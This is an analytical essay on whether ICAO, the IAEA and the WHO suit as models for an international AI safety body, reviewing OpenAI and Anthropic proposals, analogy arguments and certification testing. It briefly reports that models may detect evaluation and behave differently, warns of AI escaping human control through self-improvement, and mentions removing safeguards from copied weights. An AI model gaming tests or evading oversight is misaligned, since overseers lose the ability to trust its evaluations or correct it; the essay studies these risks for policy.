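# Aviation, the IAEA and the WHO as models for an international AI safety body

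## The three organisations and the AI problem they are compared to

Advocates of an intergovernmental organisation for AI safety include company heads, United Nations officials and scholars, but they disagree about what powers it should have. Some want a forum that publishes standards, while others want an agency with inspectors and the power to hold back a project. Most explain their proposals by comparing them to an existing organisation. The usual models are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the rules for international flying; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons; and the World Health Organization (WHO), which coordinates the response to epidemics.

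In the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for a "US-led international forum" that would set accepted standards, give impartial analysis of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he offered global aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models for the forum.

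Those models have little in common. ICAO writes technical rules that states put into their own law. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, is not based on a treaty, and its members follow its recommendations only because they have agreed to. Altman had suggested the forum two weeks earlier, at a lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit in France. There, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister and a former chair of the Financial Stability Board, compared it to the board, according to an OpenAI official cited in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Someone could therefore agree to a forum like the existing ones without knowing whether it would employ inspectors.

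### Three years of proposals from one company

OpenAI has made calls like this since 2023, and its earliest version asked for the strongest powers. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in most fields. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing resources. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely a system was used. They also raised the idea of a worldwide limit on how fast AI capability may grow each year. Companies would begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits,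 and each country would decide what an AI may say.

*Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that by July 2024 Altman was calling for a US-led coalition of democracies and citing a much milder example, ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates internet names and addresses. He returned to the IAEA in a speech in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, where he predicted that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centres than outside them, and said that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he singled out the ability to respond rapidly when circumstances change. That is an odd thing to want from the IAEA, whose core work is patient bookkeeping and inspection. Fast response to a spreading threat is closer to what governments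 expect of the WHO.

In May 2026 OpenAI backed a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). A month later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They argued that commercial and national competition is hard for any one developer to escape, so an international organisation should make it possible for the world to act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Altman kept some of this in the July article, writing that the forum could act as a governance mechanism over the companies and guard against unsafe racing. In a passage reproduced by the blogger Reece (2026), he added that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". Altman runs one of the companies that would come under those rules,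 and the forum would also decide who gets access to their products.

The most detailed version, from 21 September 2026, is also the least coercive towards governments. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as writing that its proposed technical standards "would not be licenses" or approval requirements, and that each national government would decide whether and how to write them into law. Any compulsion would therefore come from within each country. Earlier that month Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It is doubtful that the US government wants to lead such an effort, since President Trump told the UN that same September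 that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI.

### What the body would have to govern

All these proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable yet built. To train one, developers run a program that feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, and later gives it tasks. After each step, the program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its next answer. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and once training ends they hold everything the model has learned.

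Training takes a great deal of compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, which engineers count in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). Lawmakers have used compute to define which models count as frontier models. California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, a threshold ten times lower. A developer can fall under both laws, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is written to cover both definitions. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what a modern AI chip can do, would need more than 3,000 years to reach the Californian threshold. Ten thousand of them running at full speed would need about four months.

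OpenAI's 2023 proposal suggested that an international authority could track frontier projects through their compute and electricity use, since a building with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide. Inspectors can walk round an aircraft or an enrichment plant, as SiliconANGLE points out, but AI training happens inside data centres with little outside visibility, so it is much harder to tell whether a company is keeping to an agreed rule.

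The finished weights are harder still to control, because they are a computer file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, which takes far less compute than training it did. They can also strip out the developer's safeguards with a little further training. Nothing goes missing when a thief copies the file. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these open-weight models after release.

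Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all sent executives to the G7 lunch, and Chinese developers are some months behind the leaders. Lehane wants frontier rules to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build these systems, which is an unusually short list for a regulator. But Lehane also expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. The list would stay short only if the regulator covered the newest capabilities and stopped covering last year's, which may already be dangerous.

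How dangerous AI is depends on the risk. Three risks come up often in the proposals, and all three are on the list of hazards OpenAI uses for its own risk assessments.

Cyberattack is the most immediate risk. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a Critical model as one that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. An attacker in any country could use such a model against systems in any other.

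The fear about biological weapons is that an AI model could help someone without expert training make a pathogen. In New Delhi, Altman called this an obvious example of a danger that no single AI system can defend against, because very capable biology models will be available as open source. A pathogen released in one country would spread to others.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct or stop them. Much of the worry concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly build their own successors. Constantin reports that OpenAI has warned that careless use of this method could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understand. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief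 executive of Anthropic, both raised the danger of losing control at the UN Security Council on 23 September, and that Amodei said badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

In each case, a country with strict rules is still exposed to what happens in countries with lax ones. This is the basic argument for acting internationally, and states have already accepted a version of it for aircraft, nuclear material and disease.

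### ICAO, the IAEA and the WHO

All three organisations belong to states. Companies cannot be members, and none of the three has a police force or can fine a government.

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, which 52 states signed in Chicago in December 1944, created ICAO and took effect in 1947. ICAO has 193 member states, a headquarters in Montréal, a staff in the hundreds and a regular budget of a little over 100 million Canadian dollars a year. Its Council, a group of states that the full membership elects every three years, adopts the technical rules annexed to the convention, known here as ICAO standards. They cover subjects from pilot licences to accident investigation, and states apply them through national law. A state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard may depart from it if it notifies ICAO. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, punish an airline or close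 a country's airspace, but it can bring states together quickly. *Honouring the victims of 9/11* (Onuma and Salazar, 2026) recalls that 169 countries met in Montréal within two weeks of the attacks of September 2001 and unanimously adopted a resolution against the use of aircraft as weapons. The treaties that grew out of it followed nine years later, in 2010. In ATC News' *Global economic reform is essential to the transformation of international air transport* (2026), Toshiyuki Onuma credits the 1944 convention with the standardisation and trust on which every international journey depends. This is a fair description of the method, though Onuma heads the ICAO Council.

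The IAEA began work in Vienna in 1957, when its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force. It has 182 member states and about 2,500 staff, and its regular budget has grown from €352 million in 2011 to more than €400 million a year. The agency has always had two jobs, spreading the peaceful use of nuclear technology and making sure that its help is not used for military ends. For the second job it runs safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The Statute alone lets it apply safeguards only to material and equipment it has supplied, or where states ask it to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended its reach by obliging members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. The treaty does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to do so. When a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the agency's 35-member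 Board of Governors can call on it to remedy the breach, withdraw the agency's assistance and report the case to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot shut a reactor or order a state to disarm, and its safety standards are only advisory for most plants.

The WHO, based in Geneva, is the largest of the three. Governments adopted its constitution in 1946, and it came into force on 7 April 1948. The organisation had 194 member states and about 9,400 staff at the start of 2025, when the United States gave a year's notice of withdrawal. Deep cuts followed, and member states approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 combined. Formally, the WHO has a stronger legal power than many international organisations, because its assembly can adopt regulations on the spread of disease that bind every member state that does not reject them in time. The current set, the International Health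 Regulations, requires states to notify the WHO of certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The director-general can declare an international health emergency and recommend how states should respond, but states may ignore the recommendations. The WHO cannot close a border or order a lockdown, and its experts can enter a country only with the government's permission.

### ICAO is not the FAA

People who want "aviation-style" oversight of AI are often thinking of a national regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rather than ICAO. Before a new airliner can enter service, the FAA checks its design against American safety rules and, if the design meets them, issues a type certificate. The FAA also licenses pilots and airlines, fines those that break the rules, and can ground a whole fleet. The EU's aviation safety agency certifies Airbus designs in much the same way. ICAO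 sets minimum rules for states and leaves the certification of aircraft to their regulators.

After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in five months, regulators grounded the aircraft separately in March 2019. China's regulator ordered the country's airlines to stop flying it on 11 March, European regulators acted the next day, and the FAA followed the day after that. Each decided under its own law, and ICAO had no authority to decide for them.

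This distinction sorts the AI proposals better than the word "aviation" does. OpenAI's plan of September 2026 resembles ICAO in that it has common standards that each government may or may not turn into law. It is if anything looser, since ICAO members must declare where they depart from a standard. Amodei's preference for rules like the FAA's concerns national regulators, and a country could adopt such rules without any international body. OpenAI's 2023 proposal fits neither pattern, because its authority would inspect and test every large AI project in the world and restrict its use. That would combine the FAA's power over products with the IAEA's inspectors, and extend that power to companies in every country. States have not given ICAO, the IAEA or the WHO anything close to this authority.

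## What an argument from one institution to another has to show

Proposals for an international AI body usually rest on an analogy, and their authors seldom write out its steps. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes the IAEA and the WHO as institutional references for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the IAEA behind it, one of the clearest historical analogues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* defines an analogical argument as one that starts from accepted similarities between two things and concludes that they are alike in some further way. The similarities can support the conclusion, strongly or weakly, but they never guarantee it. For an AI body the argument runs roughly like this:

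1. An institution reduced some harm in its own field.
2. It managed this because of certain features of that field.
3. AI has those features too.
4. So a similar institution would reduce the harm from AI.

### How each step can fail

Treaties in general have a poor record, though people who cite an existing organisation tend to assume that it worked. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies of what international treaties had achieved, pooled the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis, and found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Their institute's summary, the Global Strategy Lab's *GSL Publishes Groundbreaking Global Legal Epidemiological Research* (2022), lists six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties were associated with measurable progress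 towards their aims. Of the treaty mechanisms the researchers compared (complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement), only enforcement was associated with greater success.

Neither aviation nor health is among the six fields, so the result does not test ICAO or the WHO directly, and security treaties could have a poor average even if one of them worked well. Still, the result counts against any plan that relies on transparency alone. OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 has no international enforcement.

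An institution may also have succeeded for reasons other than the ones people want to copy. The sociologist John Downer argues this about airliners. Before the FAA certifies a new design, the manufacturer must show that each safety-critical system will run for more than a billion flight-hours, on average, before it fails. Testing one such system for that long would take over 114,000 years, so engineers test the parts and calculate the rest. If a system fails only when two independent parts fail together, engineers multiply the parts' chances of failure to get the system's. By this calculation, two engines that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. But real engines are not fully independent. Both can fail for the same reason, or one can explode and damage the whole aircraft.

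On paper, then, the FAA's figures should be unreliable, yet decades of flying have borne them out. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) attributes this to regulators' reliance in practice on the record of earlier, very similar aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, the aircraft fly enormous numbers of hours, and investigators learn from the crashes. Concorde broke with the standard design and had none of these advantages. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in a fatal crash in 2000. A single crash is weak evidence for a rate, but at that rate the Boeing 737, with about 232 million flights over the same period, would have had more than 4,600 fatal crashes. If Downer is right, a government that copied the FAA's tests to regulate a new technology would be copying the less important part of the system.

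Even if someone has identified the right features, AI may lack them. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium, count centrifuges and analyse samples, but no comparable instrument measures what an AI model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adds that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve the problem. An AI inspectorate with all the IAEA's rights of access could therefore still be unable to tell whether a model was safe.

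Finally, AI might share every feature that helped in the old field but also have a difficulty that the old field lacked. In *The Wrong Trousers*, Prins and Rayner (2007) argue that this happened with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set targets for greenhouse gas emissions. They say its drafters borrowed hastily from treaties on ozone, sulphur emissions and nuclear weapons, which were "plausible but inappropriate precedents". Those problems were complicated, but each had a defined end that states could reach, whereas climate change involves the whole supply of fossil energy and has no such end. Prins and Rayner also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, may have done more to limit warming as a side effect than Kyoto would have done if every party had fully complied.

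*The Wrong Trousers* is a polemic, and others blame Kyoto's failure on the countries that stayed out, above all the United States. Prins and Rayner reply that Kyoto also failed in Europe and Japan, which had joined eagerly. Their reply does not prove that the borrowed design was at fault, since a treaty can have several weaknesses at once. But AI does look more like climate change than like ozone, because it has uses across the whole economy and governments have not agreed on how safe is safe enough.

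A new body can also resemble an existing one but lack the treaty that supports it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA is supported by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while ICAO has no non-proliferation regime. An "IAEA for AI" without an equivalent treaty would be closer to the IAEA of 1957, which had a much narrower right to inspect.

### Is a nuclear comparison useful if the fields differ?

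Critics of nuclear comparisons mostly dispute that AI shares the relevant features. They point out that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that it has many ordinary uses, while a nuclear weapon has a single use. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, replies that much of the scholarship does not depend on close similarity.

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked the reference lists of the works selected. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. Hatz left out works that did not engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, those that made no recommendations for AI, and those that only proposed extending existing agreements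 to things like AI-enabled weapons, which left 43 works. Because works without recommendations were excluded, an author who simply concluded that the comparison was useless would probably have dropped out of the sample. The review is therefore better evidence of how people use the analogy than of how many experts accept it.

The 43 works fall into four problem areas. Those on the early development of the technology look at how scientists and governments handled nuclear fission before anyone had rules for it. Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, for example, describes how Soviet spies got past its security, and concludes that AI developers cannot put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind. Works on international security and strategy borrow ideas about arms races and deterrence. Authors writing about international institutions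 and agreements discuss the IAEA a great deal, though most also stress its limits and many reject copying any single organisation. The remaining works, on safety regulation within countries, draw on the oversight of nuclear power stations and are fairly optimistic.

Across these areas Hatz finds three uses of the analogy that remain valid even though the fields differ greatly. It can supply concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers refrain from racing for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. It can also supply warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union had rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.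 They infer that rivals will not accept an AI scheme that locks in one country's lead, which is a problem for anyone proposing a forum led by the United States. Finally, the analogy can broaden what people consider politically possible. Senior officials once took international control of atomic energy seriously, so it is harder to dismiss an equally radical plan for AI as unthinkable.

None of this justifies copying a design. A concept like deterrence helps to frame a question, but whether AI rivals could deter one another depends on facts about AI, such as whether they can detect each other's projects in time. The Baruch Plan shows that a bold proposal can get a hearing, but not that it would have worked, because nobody carried it out.

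The warnings depend on similarity between the cases more than Hatz suggests. The Soviet refusal of 1946 is evidence about Chinese behaviour today only if China is in a comparable position and would see the offer in a comparable way. An argument for copying an institution needs the same claim about shared features. Hatz adds that it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is true, but we learn it by studying AI, and it counts against copying the policy.

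Hatz largely concedes the point, writing that these uses do not need the close similarity that "direct policy transfer would demand". The defence therefore supports scholars who use nuclear history to help them think about AI, but offers little support to a politician who wants to set up an IAEA for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes an analogy's heuristic role, which is to suggest ideas, from its role in justifying a conclusion, though the entry does not treat the two roles as completely separate.

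Analogies carry some risk even as a source of ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading one can become entrenched when researchers start producing data to fit it. Compute governance shows both the value and the risk of analogies. Scholars who knew how states control uranium looked for a comparable physical input to AI and settled on chips. This was productive because advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain. But the comparison also draws attention away from the weights of trained models, which have no direct nuclear parallel. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged this limit in the work Hatz reviews.

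### Functions instead of whole institutions

Another response to the mismatch is to compare functions instead of whole organisations. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models according to what each institution would do.

| Model | What the body would do | Existing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establish what experts know about a problem | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
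| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Help states agree on a response | G7, G20, OECD |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules and help states apply them | ICAO, World Trade Organization, IAEA |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Stop the spread or reckless use of a dangerous technology | IAEA safeguards, arms control treaties |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Give early warning and coordinate the reaction | Financial Stability Board |
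| International joint research | Pool money and scientists on a shared project | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Share the technology with those who lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |

The IAEA appears in three rows of Maas and Villalobos's catalogue, and they suggest its 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents as a neglected example for a fourth, the emergency row. "An IAEA for AI" could therefore mean at least four different things. They list the WHO's emergency declaration as another neglected example, which is surprising given how often speakers mention the WHO. The catalogue shows what people have proposed, and they admit that they did not always assess whether a model achieves its aims, so a model's popularity does not establish even the first step of the argument.

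Microsoft, which develops AI and rents out computing power, reached a similar position after inviting specialists on six international institutions, including ICAO and the IAEA, to a workshop in October 2023. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) concludes that the question should be less which institution is the best analogy than which functions AI governance needs. It names four: monitoring and managing risks of global significance, setting common standards and helping states apply them consistently, building scientific agreement, and widening access to the technology. It also draws on the political scientist Robert Keohane's account of how international institutions can help information flow, deter rule-breaking, and make cooperation easier. This account is useful for checking a proposal, because a body that only circulates information will not solve a problem in which companies or states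 gain from breaking the rules.

Comparing functions is the better method. It lets someone borrow the WHO's outbreak reporting without its budget, or the IAEA's inspections without its work on nuclear power. Its weakness is that some functions depend on others. Microsoft itself describes the IAEA's technical help with nuclear power as part of a "bargain" in which states accept safeguards. Copying the inspections without the help would give states one less reason to let inspectors in. Anyone borrowing a function therefore has to ask what else it depended on, and the four-step argument applies to a single function as well as to a whole organisation.

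### Six questions for every model

The following questions are about features of a field that determine whether a borrowed function can work there. The answers do not add up to a score, because some functions need features that others do not. For example, certification needs an exact standard of safety, but a warning network can be useful without one.

1. Is there a measurable standard of safety? A regulator that refuses approval has to be able to state what the product failed to meet. Aviation has failure rates per flight-hour, which years of service later confirm or refute. Microsoft described the science of AI evaluation in 2024 as "unsettled", and noted that the compute used in training does not directly indicate whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

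2. Can inspectors see and count what they regulate? They can count chips, as they can uranium. Mauricio Baker, in a study that Hatz reviews, argued that checking an AI agreement might become no harder than the nuclear checks that have succeeded, provided that the checks concentrated on hardware and that governments prepared the methods in advance. Copies of a model's weights are much harder to count.

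3. Does the product stay the same after approval? Downer's account of airliners depends on designs that barely change. Developers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools within weeks, and so can anyone else who holds the weights. The US Food and Drug Administration has a procedure for AI medical devices that go on changing after approval, but according to Rost it had not authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that includes frontier models.

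4. Do those who know of trouble gain by reporting it? A company whose model has misbehaved, or a government with an outbreak, usually finds out before anyone else. If a report is likely to bring a lawsuit or closed borders, they have a reason to keep quiet, and a legal duty to report does not remove it.

5. Is anyone trying to defeat the system? Metal fatigue does not adapt to an inspector's methods, but a government with a secret weapons programme does. An AI body might have to deal with dishonest states and companies as well as thieves who want the weights. If models behave differently under test, it could also get a false result from a developer who had hidden nothing.

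6. How fast must it act? The IAEA opened in 1957, adopted an early safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against proliferation after the treaty of 1968, and gained stronger powers of verification only in 1997. Critics cited by Maas and Villalobos doubt that AI allows that much time, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise counts the slow pace of diplomacy among the limits that an AI institution would have to reckon with. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and rated one of its models "Critical" for cyber capability less than four years later.

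## Certifying a product before release

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until a regulator has approved the design, and the manufacturer must supply evidence that the design is safe. Amodei wants a comparable check on frontier models. Whether such a check could work depends on what aviation regulators examine and how much of their confidence comes from tests.

### From design to grounding

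*Aircraft certification*, by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the agency's four steps for approving a new design. The manufacturer presents the project, and EASA sets the certification basis, the safety and environmental rules that the aircraft must meet. EASA starts from the rules in force on the day of the application, so the manufacturer has a stable target. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance for each rule, such as a calculation or a flight test, and must also address any unusual features of the design. EASA must accept this programme and decides how closely its own experts will follow the work.

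Proving compliance is the longest stage of certification. Engineers analyse the structure, engines, controls and electrical systems, run simulations and make test flights. They also test on the ground whether the structure can survive bird strikes and metal fatigue. EASA's experts read the documents and watch some of the tests, examining the riskier areas more closely. The agreed certification basis for a large aircraft lasts five years, and EASA can extend it. If EASA is satisfied with the evidence, it issues the type certificate. Foreign regulators such as the FAA review the design in parallel, under agreements with the EU.

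The type certificate covers only the design. A manufacturer also needs production approval, and the regulator checks that its factory builds aircraft that match the approved design. Each finished aircraft also gets its own airworthiness certificate. Companies that design aircraft need approval too. According to EASA's *From idea to the sky*, they must show that they have the right organisation, procedures, skills and resources.

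Regulators keep their power over an aircraft after it enters service. When they learn of an unsafe condition, they issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires operators to inspect the aircraft, repair it or change how they fly it. In serious cases they ground it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon, and the next day the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place, a fault that a design review could not have found. The FAA also capped Boeing's production of the MAX.

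AI developers would hardly need production approval, because every copy of a model's weights is identical to the original. Other parts of the product do vary, such as the filters that screen the model's answers and the tools it can use.

### The one-in-a-billion target

Aviation regulators tolerate some failures. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance for manufacturers, sorts failures by the severity of their effects and gives a maximum frequency for each class.

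| Class of failure | Typical effect | Should happen no more than about once in |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 billion flight hours |

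The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all such faults together to cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an airliner had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the allowed risk, or one in a billion flight hours. The FAA has kept these numbers because aircraft designed with their help have proved acceptably safe in service, which is the kind of justification Downer would expect.

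The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure before it approves a design. With narrow exceptions, the design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also rejects a favourable calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### What tests can prove

Suppose testers run a system *n* times and see no failures. If the chance of failure in each run is *p*, the chance of getting *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, that value is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

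A manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show by testing alone that such failures are rarer than one in a billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, reaches the same conclusion about computer programs. It also rejects the usual alternative, which is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and trust that the versions will not fail together, because nobody can test that independence to the required level either.

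A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, considers a system whose true failure rate is half the permitted maximum. If testers make just enough runs for the 3/*n* rule, this system will fail at least one run in 78% of tests. Testers would have to allow some failures and make more than six times as many runs to pass it four times out of five while still passing a system at the limit only 5% of the time.

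Aviation gets around the problem with the kind of calculation Downer described. Engineers start from a catastrophe and work back through the combinations of faults that could produce it, looking for anything that could make several parts fail together, such as a fire or a shared manufacturing error. The FAA acknowledges that complex software has too many possible states to test them all. Manufacturers instead write down everything the software must do, check that these requirements are correct and complete, and verify that the design meets them.

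AI developers have no equivalent analysis, so they depend much more on tests. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures daily. The true number might be far lower, and most failures would probably do little harm, but the tests could not confirm either point.

Even this calculation favors the developer, because it assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, that the runs are independent, that the graders notice every failure, and that the model doesn't change after testing. Attackers break the first assumption because they deliberately search for weaknesses. A trick that works once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once if an attacker's program tries it 100,000 times.

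AI has an advantage over aircraft because developers can run many tests at once. A large developer could afford three billion short runs, which would cost $30 million at one cent each. If all of them were clean, the upper limit on failures would fall to one a day for a model with a billion daily uses. But nobody can draw a random sample of next year's uses. Three billion answers would also be too many for people to read, so another program would have to grade them, and it would make mistakes far more often than once in a billion answers.

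### Amodei's proposal and OpenAI's

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported laws that made developers publish their safety procedures and test results. Amodei thought that stricter rules, written before anyone knew what form the dangers would take, would miss the important ones. He changed his position on 10 June, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage AI could do in cyberattacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the best comparison for now is with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants AI regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA.

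Under the plan proposed by Anthropic's CEO, a qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold in four areas: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. The testers could be civil servants or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* judged at the time that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

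Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the same day, sets out the detailed rules. They would cover developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The compute figure is a tenth of the one in California's law, which Anthropic had earlier called an acceptable starting point. Each developer would have to test its own models, publish a risk report at least every six months, and regularly engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports and the most capable models, then publish a review.

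Anthropic's framework is looser than the comparison with the FAA suggests. An airliner without a type certificate stays on the ground, whatever the reason for the delay. The framework does not require every release to wait for an outside evaluator's verdict, and it offers governments several ways to block a model. In the most detailed version, an agency would step in after finding a violation. A developer would be in violation if it failed to publish the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then impose fines, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that governments could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own view of the risk, which would give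 the evaluator's judgement more weight than the agency's.

Amodei also says the comparison with aircraft would stop working if the most powerful AI systems came to resemble nuclear material that could be used in weapons, and threatened humanity itself instead of "just" public safety. Governments might then need more aggressive measures than the ones he proposes. He expects this could happen relatively soon, but he gives no test for recognising when it has, and he thinks it would be premature to write those measures now. The distinction is sound, because aviation regulators accept a small number of accidents and learn from them, and they could not regulate that way if the first accident might be irreparable. But a government that waits for clear evidence of such a danger may have little time to build the stricter system.

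Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which would eventually require the most capable models to undergo evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The one practical sanction OpenAI proposes is that federal agencies would stop using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation.

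Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary that shares OpenAI's title, objects that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is not a gatekeeper. Publicity and lawsuits may discipline a developer in ordinary cases, but they cannot undo a catastrophe. Khan also points out that the rule on deadlines constrains developers least when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. In aviation, by contrast, the aircraft is delayed if the regulator is late. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that federal testing should shift the emphasis "toward preventing harm before it occurs", but CAISI could do this only by persuasion if it had no power to stop a release.

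*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes more direct control. Government examiners would test models and check each developer's safety plan against binding federal standards. In an emergency, senior officials could also halt development or recall a model. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The proposal covers models that a company uses only internally, which a check before public release would miss.

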